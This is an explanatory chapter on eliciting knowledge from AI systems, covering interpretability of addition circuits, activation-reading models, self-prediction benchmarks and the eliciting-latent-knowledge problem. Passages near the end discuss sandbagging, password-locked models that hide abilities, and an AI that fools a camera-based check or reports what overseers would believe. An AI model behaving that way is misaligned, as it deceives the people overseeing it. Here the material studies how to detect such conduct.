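Language models could make knowledge elicitation much cheaper, because a model can ask follow-up questions for as long as the expert is willing to answer. There is still little good evidence that this works. In 2025, Gianlucca Zuin and colleagues had a language model question simulated employees of simulated companies to reconstruct descriptions of company data, and it recovered nearly all the information. But the study tested whether the model could find the right person and ask the right question, not whether it could help people describe a skill they perform automatically.

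There is more evidence about giving written practice to AI agents. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes how Yahoo, where Bakal works, put engineering practices that had often gone unwritten into 87 agent skills, which are instruction files that agents can read. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers estimated that they saved an average of 2.6 hours a week. These estimates concern how useful the files are, not how much of anyone's expertise they contain. Bakal also cites conflicting results from other studies. In one, instruction files shortened agents' running time by 28%, but in another, files written by either developers or language models raised costs by over 20% and lowered the success rate.

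Using a model to interview experts raises the same problem that Burton and colleagues found with people who knew nothing about a field. The model's training text covers most occupations well enough for it to write plausible instructions without learning anything from the interview. A fair test would give some novices instructions based on an interview and others instructions that the same model wrote without one. If the interview-based instructions helped novices more, the interview would have captured something the model didn't already have.

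Agents also write down what they find out for themselves. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, describes an agent that ran a short program to create a channel in the messaging application Telegram. It looked at the format of the response, then wrote a second program to extract the channel's identifier from any such response. Monperrus regards such code as an executable form of Ryle's knowing how. The code preserves a fact about Telegram and a way of using that fact, and anyone can test it by running it. But it doesn't contain the agent's skill in working out from one response what program to write.

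### When the expert is a trained model

Like a human expert, a language model performs well but often can't describe how it does so, and researchers now face much the same problem as the knowledge engineers did. Some of the old explanations also apply. The model may have a method that is hard to reach, like the estimate Claude makes when adding. Or its method may be a large collection of narrow heuristics, like those Nikankin and colleagues found, in which case the Dreyfuses would be partly right that there is no compact rule to extract.

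Collins's explanation doesn't apply to language models. The laser builders had to spend time with each other to pass on their skill, but a developer can transfer all of a model's skill by copying its weights to another computer, even if no one understands the skill. Researchers can also run the same model thousands of times on one question, changing a single word or switching off a few neurons each time, and earlier runs don't affect later ones. A surgeon can't repeat an operation on the same patient with one decision changed, and questioning her may change how she thinks about her work.

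Looking inside the model doesn't reveal rules like MYCIN's, however. Monperrus asks whether a reader can find and read a given piece of knowledge in whatever medium carries it. In a language model, the reader finds billions of numbers. Someone still has to do the painstaking analysis that Feigenbaum described, but they can do it on the network itself as well as on what the expert says.

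## Recovering a model's algorithms by mechanistic interpretability

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it adds 36 and 59 left out an estimate it makes, which Anthropic's researchers found by examining the network. They work in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to infer a network's algorithm from its weights and activations. The algorithm they propose has to reproduce the network's answers, as a decision tree built by Trepan does, but they also want evidence that its steps take place inside the network.

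An investigation usually goes roughly like this:

1. Find features, such as the one for a sum near 92.
2. Trace which features influence each other and the output.
3. Form a hypothesis about the algorithm.
4. Change some activations and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

The last step is needed because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. Some researchers begin with the hypothesis instead, as Dalton did when searching Olmo for the carry used in column addition.

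### Tracing an unwritten step

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised that "Austin" tends to follow such a sentence.

One way to investigate is activation patching, which Kantamneni and Tegmark used on GPT-J. A researcher runs the model on the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", which changes the answer to Sacramento. The researcher then copies the activations at one layer and one word from this run into a run of the original sentence. If the model now answers "Sacramento", those activations carry information that determines the answer. Repeating this for every layer and word maps where the information is. But the map doesn't show what the information is, since the copied activations might represent Oakland, California or already Sacramento.

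Looking at single neurons seldom settles this, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few patterns from a very large set:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a pattern and $f_i$ is how active that pattern is. Training pushes almost all of the $f_i$ to zero on any given input, so researchers call the patterns sparse features. They label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. For example, if those texts are all about Texas, they call the feature a Texas feature. These labels are human judgements and may be wrong.

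In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a related method with 30 million features. They replaced the neurons in Claude's MLP layers with these features to build a "replacement model" that behaves approximately like Claude. To make up the difference on each prompt, they added correction terms that nobody can interpret. They also copied Claude's attention unchanged, so the method doesn't explain why Claude attends to one word and not another.

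They use the replacement model to draw an attribution graph, a diagram for a single prompt whose arrows show how much each feature contributes to other features and to the output. They remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so Claude seems to use both the route through Texas and the direct one.

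The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than the patching map, because the researchers had identified what they were changing.

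Using the same method, researchers found Claude planning rhymes in poems. Claude followed a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed which last word was likely, but only when done at the line break. The researchers found such features in about half the poems they examined.

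### A network that adds on circles

The most complete accounts of a network's algorithm concern much smaller networks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that learned only addition modulo 113, in which numbers start again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 is 37.

The network places each number on several circles and finds the position of the sum by the trigonometric identities that Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed for full-sized language models. It then has to turn a position into an answer. For every candidate answer $c$, it computes a score that is roughly

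$$\sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113},$$

where $k$ takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, one for each circle. When $c$ is correct, $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113 and every cosine equals 1. These are the scores for 100 + 50 if all five circles have equal weight, which is only approximately true of the network:

| Candidate answer | Score from the circle with $k = 14$ | Score from all five circles |
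|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

One circle gives 37 and 45 nearly the same score, and a little noise could reverse their order. Other circles give 45 low scores, so the correct answer, 37, has a clear lead once the network adds the scores.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing parts of the network with the formulas they thought those parts computed. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network this way didn't change its accuracy. When they kept only the components of the output for the five circles, the network's error fell by 70%, so the other components had been noise. Removing any one of the five made the error much larger.

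Understanding the network's method also made it possible to detect progress that its answers didn't show. Early in training, the network memorised the 30% of sums it was given, but for thousands more rounds it did badly on the others. Then it quite suddenly became almost perfect on those too, a change that researchers call grokking. By measuring how much the network relied on its circles, Nanda and colleagues found that the general method had been developing gradually while the scores on new sums stayed low. Someone who had only tested its answers at that stage would have concluded that it was still just memorising.

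### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can learn to add by a different algorithm. They trained two small networks on addition modulo 59. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, but only one used the trigonometric method, which the paper calls the clock algorithm because it adds angles as the hand of a clock does. The paper calls the other network's method the pizza algorithm.

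On a clock face with 12 numbers, the clock algorithm adds 8 and 6 by starting at 8 and turning by the angle of 6, half a turn, to reach 2. The pizza algorithm instead finds the point halfway between 8 and 6, which lies inside the circle in the direction of 7. For every pair of numbers that adds up to 2, such as 1 and 1 or 12 and 2, the halfway point lies on the same line through the centre, the line from 1 to 7. Each possible answer has its own line, and the area nearest to each line forms two opposite slices of the pizza. To get the answer, the network only has to identify which pair of slices contains the halfway point.

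The pizza algorithm has a weakness. The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so the point halfway between them is the centre of the circle, where all the slices meet. The same is true of 11 and 5, although 10 + 4 is 2 on the clock and 11 + 5 is 4. If $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, multiplied by the circle's $k$, the two algorithms give a candidate $c$ these scores:

$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

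The extra factor in the pizza score is close to zero when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite on a circle. A pizza network should therefore be less confident about such pairs, while a clock network's confidence should not depend on the distance between the numbers. Zhong and colleagues found that confidence varied with distance in this way in one network but not in the other. When they restricted the pizza network to one of its circles, it got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for numbers certain distances apart. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because numbers opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

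With single circles left in place, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores. The clock formula accounted for about 75%, even though this network wasn't using the clock algorithm. A researcher who knew only about the clock might have accepted the clock formula as a slightly noisy fit.

The networks learned different algorithms because their attention differed. The clock algorithm has to multiply coordinates, and attention makes multiplication easy. One network's attention was fixed and couldn't do this, so it learned the pizza algorithm, which needs only absolute values. Other networks used either several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm or methods that didn't involve circles.

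The number of algorithms also depends on how abstractly one describes them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single algorithm for the task, so the clock and the pizza might be two versions of one method. But from that more abstract description, one could not predict that only the pizza network has trouble with opposite numbers.

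Researchers' findings also depend on their mathematical tools. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use a messy combination of all possible circles. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they looked messy because researchers had analysed them with mathematics suited to addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, their product is $3^5$, which is 5, so one can multiply by adding exponents. When researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, they found that the networks used a few circles, much as networks that add do. Failure to find a simple algorithm is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks one.

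All of these networks are toy models, each trained on a single task, and Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to analyse theirs. The 2023 work is now mostly of historical interest, but researchers have since found number circles in ordinary language models, and Goodfire says it wouldn't have discovered Llama's addition module without knowing about these circles. Attribution graphs have extended this kind of analysis to a commercial model and to tasks such as writing poetry, though they cover far less of the network's computation than the toy-model analyses did.

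### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

Interpretability can also give people skills they didn't have. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still predict many human chess concepts from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lacked.

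Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared its activations along the continuation it preferred, $z_t^{+}$, with those along worse ones, $z_t^{-}$. They then searched for a direction $v$, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, such that

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at each step $t$. Such a direction picks out something that is more present in the good plan than in the bad ones. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.)

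The researchers kept one of these directions only if they could teach its concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions exemplifying that concept. This eliminated 97.6% of the directions. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could describe them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

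| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Taken together, they improved from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, they did better on 8, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to a different square, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, which allowed White to sacrifice the queen several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles for this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

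The result is encouraging, but four people is a very small sample. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. They had controlled for something like this with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which improved more when it studied positions for one concept than when it studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. No grandmaster studied random positions, so we can't tell how much of their improvement came from the particular concepts.

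It is more certain that AlphaZero itself can use such directions. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues strengthened directions for known strategic themes in AlphaZero's activations, and the model got better at puzzles on those themes.

No one described the concepts to the grandmasters. The researchers' method doesn't produce descriptions, and they warn that their own attempts to describe the concepts may miss something. The result partly meets Michie's ultra-strong criterion, since people performed better after studying what a machine had learned, but nobody expressed that knowledge in explicit symbols. The grandmasters learned from examples, somewhat as the laser builders learned by visiting each other's laboratories. An intellectualist can still say that they learned facts, such as that *this* is a way to improve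 White's position, with the example showing what "this" means.

### Turning activations into text

In a newer method, one model reads another's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced this task in 2024 as LatentQA. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built on it to develop models meant to answer any such question.

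A reader starts as a copy of the model whose activations it will read. Its prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation $v$ from the other model to the reader's own activation $h$, scaled so that the two have the same size:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The researchers then train the reader on about a million examples with known answers. In some, the reader answers questions about hidden instructions the other model was following, such as what tone to use. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text or predicts the words just before or after the point where the activations came from.

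Researchers can check such a reader only against a fact that is somewhere in the model and that they know independently. Karvonen and colleagues used models that others had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Their reader named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the network. With models that followed secret encoded instructions, it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52%. But methods that didn't look inside did as well or better on some of these tests. The best of them had the model continue a user's message that began "The secret is".

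The reader might also reconstruct the text that the model was processing and answer from that, as anyone who read the prompt could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says this possibility makes readers hard to evaluate, and also finds problems in the standard training data. One check is to train a model on facts about invented people and then give it a prompt containing only a person's name, so that reconstructing the prompt wouldn't reveal, for example, what food that person likes. On this test, the readers for three open models averaged about 14%, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku got 35%. The open models could answer over 80% of such questions when asked directly, so their readers missed most of what the models could say. The readers' wrong answers also look much like their right ones, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty.

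A reader should be better at reporting what a model represents than how it computes. Given Claude's activations during 36 + 59 and asked how Claude was adding, a reader might well describe carrying the 1, because it learned about addition from the same kind of text as Claude and its training includes no correct descriptions of the algorithms models use. Researchers would still have to check its answer by changing activations. It would be more promising to ask the reader whether the sum is near 92. If suppressing Claude's features for the approximate sum made the reader less sure, but didn't affect a control reader given only the text, the reader would probably be detecting Claude's estimate.

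### How much a successful test proves

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, so their work is good evidence that Claude sometimes reasons in two steps or plans a rhyme, but not that it usually does. The method may also work best where the model's algorithm is simple, in which case the published examples make the model look simpler than it is.

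Many of the interventions are also unnaturally strong, like the enlarged circles in Llama. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value rather than to zero. Such strong changes may activate pathways that do nothing in ordinary use. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues raised this objection to some methods of this kind in 2023. Copying activations from a real prompt reduces the problem, because the network produces those activations on its own. Researchers could also start with weak interventions, gradually strengthen them, and check whether the probability of the predicted answer rises steadily from the start.

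Even a perfect test result may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to compute this with simple logical operations, such as checking that at least one input is true but not both, or checking whether only the first is true or only the second is.

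The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, so the researchers could try every possible circuit. They found 85 parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly without the rest. These had 45,543 consistent interpretations in terms of logical operations, an average of about 536 each. The researchers also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' steps. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways of mapping them onto the network. Most of these explanations contradict each other about what the network does or where it does it.

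This may exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so an explanation of how a network computes it has to fit only four cases, whereas an explanation of how a model adds has to fit thousands of sums. Consistent with this, Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network to do several tasks at once. But they found far more in larger networks, where the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

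One response is to demand more of an explanation, such as that it account for every part of the network. Nanda and colleagues came close to this with their small network, but nobody has done it for a model like Claude. Another response is to accept several explanations as long as each lets us predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where two formulations of mechanics are based on different underlying quantities but give the same predictions. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to stop a model from making a certain mistake, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to say which algorithm the model knew.

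### Did the model know the algorithm?

Researchers can recover a correct algorithm from something that knows nothing. Astronomers have worked out equations for the orbit of Mars, but Mars doesn't know them. Perhaps the researchers who traced how Claude adds numbers similarly learned a fact about Claude that Claude didn't know.

The comparison with Mars is imperfect because Mars contains nothing that represents its own position, whereas Claude has features for Texas and for a sum near 92. Changing these features changes Claude's answers accordingly. When researchers find such a feature, they find information that the model had and was using. In the Texas case, Claude can presumably also state that Dallas is in Texas.

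The algorithm is different from the information it works on. Nanda's network contains the sines and cosines of numbers, but researchers have found nothing in it that represents the trigonometric identity relating them. The identity describes how one set of activations leads to another. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) rightly calls the algorithm "clever", but that doesn't mean the network is clever or knows why the algorithm works. The network can use the identity only to add.

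Ryle pointed out that people knew how to avoid fallacies before Aristotle wrote down the rules of correct reasoning. In Ryle's view, Aristotle described a skill that people already had without knowing his rules. A follower of Ryle can say the same about a recovered algorithm. The researcher learns a fact, while the model, if it knows anything here, knows how to add. Fodor would reply that people had tacitly known the rules all along and that Aristotle made them explicit. By the same reasoning, if Claude knows how to add, the researchers have put Claude's tacit knowledge into words.

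Having several equally good explanations is a bigger problem for Fodor's side than for a researcher who only claims to have a true description, because two descriptions at different levels can both be true. If two algorithms fit everything about a network, including what happens when researchers interfere with it, it is hard to see what would make it true that the network tacitly knows one and not the other. This is Quine's objection to Chomsky, and evidence from inside the network may not always answer it. But the evidence can sometimes decide between two algorithms, as it can with the clock and the pizza, which would produce different errors.

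AlphaZero plainly has knowledge in the sense that Schut and colleagues use, since they define a concept as a unit of knowledge and knowledge as information that is useful for a task. People have also learned from AlphaZero, but that doesn't show that it knows anything in a stronger sense, as engineers can also learn about flight from the shape of a bird's wing. Nor did AlphaZero choose what to teach people. Players had already found patterns by studying its games, and the researchers used their own analysis to select puzzles that shared a concept.

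So it seems to be the researcher who knows the statement of the recovered algorithm, while the model has the information and dispositions that make the statement true. A model could still learn the statement later. Anthropic has published its account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, and newer models may well have been trained on it. If a newer model's output describes its addition as combining an estimate with an exact last digit, the description may come from what researchers wrote about the older model. Someone would have to trace the newer model's computation to find out whether it adds that way too.

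## Eliciting abilities and eliciting statements

Few people can trace a network's computation, so most have to test or question a model to find out what it can do or what it knows. AI researchers call both "elicitation". Capability elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Knowledge elicitation means getting it to state what it knows, as knowledge engineers tried to do with doctors and plant experts. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other.

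### Asking a model about a bug

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a model can find use-after-free bugs, which occur when a program releases memory and then keeps using it. She asks the model, and it replies that it can't find such bugs reliably just by reading code. She then gives it 40 new programs, 20 with a use-after-free bug and 20 without, and it sorts 37 of them correctly. She includes programs without bugs because otherwise a model that always reported a bug would get a perfect score. She has elicited the ability, but the model's statement about it was false.

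A different model might give her instructions to list every place where the program releases memory, find every variable that still points to that memory, and check whether the program uses any of them later. This is a good account of how to find the bugs, but the same model might do no better than chance on the 40 programs because it fails to track the variables. She would then have elicited a correct statement from a model that lacks the ability.

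A model might also find the bugs and give this account without working that way. For example, it might rely on suggestive variable names such as "old_session". The engineer could rename all the variables, which leaves the bugs in place, and test the model again. If its score dropped sharply, it had not just been following the memory.

### Bringing out an ability

A single plain question can make a model look much weaker than it is. In SkillsBench, agents almost always failed to identify monitoring stations at risk of flooding until they had a file naming the right statistical method. Evaluators therefore try different prompts, such as ones that include worked examples or ask the model to reason in writing first. They give the model tools, such as a way to run the program it is checking, and often allow several attempts. Some also fine-tune it on the task. METR's 2024 guidelines advise evaluators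 to examine failed attempts and separate real failures from spurious ones, such as a refusal or a badly formatted command.

The more help evaluators give, the less clear it is whether they are bringing out an ability or supplying one. If the engineer gives the model a program that detects memory errors, the two together may find every bug, even though the model only has to start the program. This matters if she wants to know what the model itself can do, but not if she wants to know what an attacker could do with it, since an attacker could use the same program.

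Fine-tuning might also teach a model a skill it lacked, because it changes the weights. Thousands of examples could do this, but a handful probably couldn't. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to perform like weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the models' full performance without the password. This suggests that brief fine-tuning can reveal an ability that prompts fail to bring out, at least when someone has hidden it this way.

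### Can models predict their own success?

Asking would be a cheap substitute for testing if models knew what they could do. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had models estimate their chance of success on 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting them. If $\hat p_i$ is the estimate for task $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, a model's overconfidence is

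$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat p_i - y_i\right).$$

This was positive for every model tested. Most models still gave somewhat higher estimates for tasks they could solve than for tasks they couldn't.

A model can distinguish the tasks it can solve from those it can't and still have unrealistic estimates of its chances. If it gave a 90% chance of success to every task it could solve and 70% to every other task, it would separate them perfectly but be badly overconfident. This matters in the second experiment, where models could accept or decline each of nine contracts in a series, each for one programming task. Success earned a dollar and failure cost a dollar, and the researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve about half of them. The hypothetical model would accept every contract, since even a 70% chance of success makes a contract look profitable, and on average it would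 earn nothing. A model with perfect foresight would average 50 cents per contract offered.

The real models made roughly rational decisions given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. It didn't get better at telling which tasks it could solve, so it seems to have learned caution rather than anything more specific about its abilities.

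Barkan and colleagues also asked models for estimates during multi-step repairs of real software. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, partly because their confidence slowly rose even on tasks they would eventually fail. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

The first two experiments excluded such reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved a task before predicting whether it would. The experiments also did not compare models with people on these tasks, and people often overestimate themselves too. The newest models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Later models may be less overconfident, since overconfidence on the Python tasks fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models.

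In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) tested whether models could predict other things about their own responses, such as whether they would find a question difficult or refuse to answer it. Models generally did poorly, and larger or more capable ones weren't consistently better. Ezra and colleagues point out that a model can't run itself to see what it would do. An AI agent with the right tools could give the question to another copy of the same model, but it would then be relying on a test, much as the engineer does.

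### Denials and demonstrations

A model can deny having an ability for reasons that have little to do with whether it has it, so its denials may not be especially credible, even though models tend to be overconfident. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and "I can't do that" may express a refusal. A model may also repeat what its training text says about older, weaker models.

A model's denial that it has an ability is good evidence only if a model with the ability would be much less likely to deny it than a model without it. Suppose a model would deny being able to find use-after-free bugs in 40% of conversations if it couldn't find them, and in 30% if it could. An engineer who began with even odds should still think, after a denial, that there is a 43% chance the model can find them. By contrast, a model that guessed which of her 40 programs had such a bug would get at least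 37 right only about once in 100 million tries.

A demonstration has limits too. The engineer needs to use new programs because the model might have memorized the bugs in published ones during training. A failed test is also much weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better prompt might have changed the result.

Evaluators also worry about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability. Barkan and colleagues note that an overconfident model would find it hard to hit a chosen score. Suppose a model expects to solve 80 of 100 questions but can solve only 60 of those 80. If it aims for a score of 50 by trying to answer 50 of the 80 correctly, it will get only about 38 right. They think current models would miss their target by enough for evaluators to notice. This is somewhat reassuring about models that aim for a precise score, but less so about a model that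 fails every question on one dangerous subject.

### The diamond and the camera

The engineer can check the model's answers because she knows which programs contain bugs. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a case in which nobody can check. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor uses the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system then looks for actions whose predicted footage people like.

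Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the pictures would look fine. Yet the predictor seems to know that something is wrong, because otherwise it couldn't correctly predict what the camera would show after the tampering. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to train a model to report such facts. Christiano and colleagues would add a part to the network, the reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

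Training the reporter on simple cases where people know the answer is the obvious method, but it could produce either of two reporters that do equally well on those cases. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The human simulator gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. Their answers differ only when people would be fooled, which is when the owner needs a truthful answer. If the training answers contain human mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

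The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for solutions, which drew 197 proposals according to its *ELK prize results*. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers differ between situations that look the same on camera, since a human simulator would answer the same way in both. But a human simulator could earn this reward by varying its answers at random among those that fit the video.

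*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the difficulty. In one example, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's judgements, all of which are right. The model may learn to predict which code is correct or which code the engineer would call correct. Both policies are perfect in training, but they give different answers on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. The paper shows that if a training method doesn't distinguish between models that perform equally well, it may produce one that predicts the engineer's judgements, even when all the feedback is right. This proves that such training can fail, but not how often it will. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the network's internals as well as its answers.

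### When there may be no sentence to extract

Christiano and colleagues' setup assumes that the model knows facts that a reporter could state. This is plausible for the diamond, but less so for a skill. If Ryle's followers are right, a model's knowledge of how to find bugs may not consist of facts, so a perfect translator would have nothing to translate when asked how the model finds them. A human simulator would still give a fluent answer, probably the textbook one about following the memory.

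If intellectualists are right, there is a fact to state, namely that a certain way of examining code is a way for the model to find these bugs. But the reporter may be unable to state it in a form that helps anyone. A full description might break the task down into operations that the model can perform and she can't, leaving her in much the same position as the pupil who watches a swimmer.

Someone who wants to act on a model's knowledge often doesn't need to know how the model reached its conclusions. The engineer can ask whether line 212 uses memory that line 180 released, and repair the program if the answer is yes. Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves to such straightforward questions about the world. The owner of the diamond needs to know that somebody tampered with the camera, but not how they did it, let alone how the predictor detected the tampering. So it may be possible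 to put a model's conclusions into words even if its method can't be.

This reply works only if something in the model's representation of the world corresponds to the question. A predictor might represent what is at each point in space, and a reporter could work out from this where the diamond is. In a worse case, the predictor's concepts might have no manageable relation to ours. Friedl and colleagues set this possibility aside by assuming that the model and its developers use the same variables to represent the world. They leave open what an honest answer would be if nothing in the model's representation corresponded to the question.

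A skilled performance may also not involve the fact one would expect. A fielder can run to where the ball will land by adjusting her speed to the angle of her gaze, without having to know where that place is. If someone stopped her halfway and asked where the ball would land, she might be unable to answer, although the question is about the world and not about her method. Similarly, a predictor's success doesn't prove that it represents the missing diamond. Success is stronger evidence of such knowledge in the predictor than in the fielder, though, because she can keep correcting her course as she watches the ball, while the predictor has to work out in advance what the camera will show. It is hard to see how it could do this in many different situations without information about what had happened to the diamond.

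### Lie, mistake or statement without access

Claude 3.5 Haiku falsely said it had carried the 1. This would be a lie if Claude had information that it had added another way and said otherwise to deceive. It would be a mistake if Claude believed it had carried the 1. It would be a statement made without access if only the problem and the answer had influenced it, and not how Claude reached 95. A statement can be both mistaken and made without access, as when ball players firmly believe a false theory about their eye movements that they have never checked.

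Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable. By this definition, Claude's false statement was honest if carrying was its best guess. But the definition doesn't depend on how sure the model is. If a model gave carrying a probability of 40% and two other methods 30% each, it would count as honest for saying "I carried the 1" without qualification, though most listeners would feel misled.

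The three explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Lie | The model has information about its method and reports it correctly when it has no reason to deceive |
| Mistake | The model relies on the false belief elsewhere, for example by predicting more errors on sums with many carries |
| No access | The statement stays the same when researchers change the method, but may change with the wording of the question |

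To test for the last of these, researchers could suppress the features for the estimate in some runs and check whether the model's account changed in the runs where it still answered correctly. They could also ask leading questions. If the model agreed in one conversation that it had rounded 59 to 60, and in another that it had carried a 1, its accounts would depend on the questions rather than the computation.

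Finding information about the method inside the network would not be enough to show that the model was lying. Eftekharizadeh stresses that this information may not affect the explanation. In the case of Claude's sum, it seems most likely that Claude explained its method without having access to it. Claude had no obvious reason to deceive anyone about carrying, and people usually explain such sums the same way.

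A model without access to its own processing could honestly say, "The answer is 95. You can check it by adding the ones and carrying the 1, but I can't tell whether I did it that way." This keeps the useful explanation and drops the claim about the model's own processing. If asked about finding bugs, the model could say that it doesn't know how reliably it finds them and suggest a test. But such disclaimers are informative only if the model makes them when it lacks access and leaves them out when it has it. A model that has just written out a column addition and used the steps should say so, since claiming that it can't tell would be false modesty.

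Training models to answer this way is difficult if the only feedback comes from people who read the answers. Friedl and colleagues also prove that a model that does as well as possible on evaluators' feedback will repeat any of their mistakes that it can learn to predict. If raters accept "I carried the 1" as a correct account of any sum, such a model will give that account regardless of how it adds. To reward the right answer, developers need evidence about the computation itself, such as *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* uses for simpler questions.
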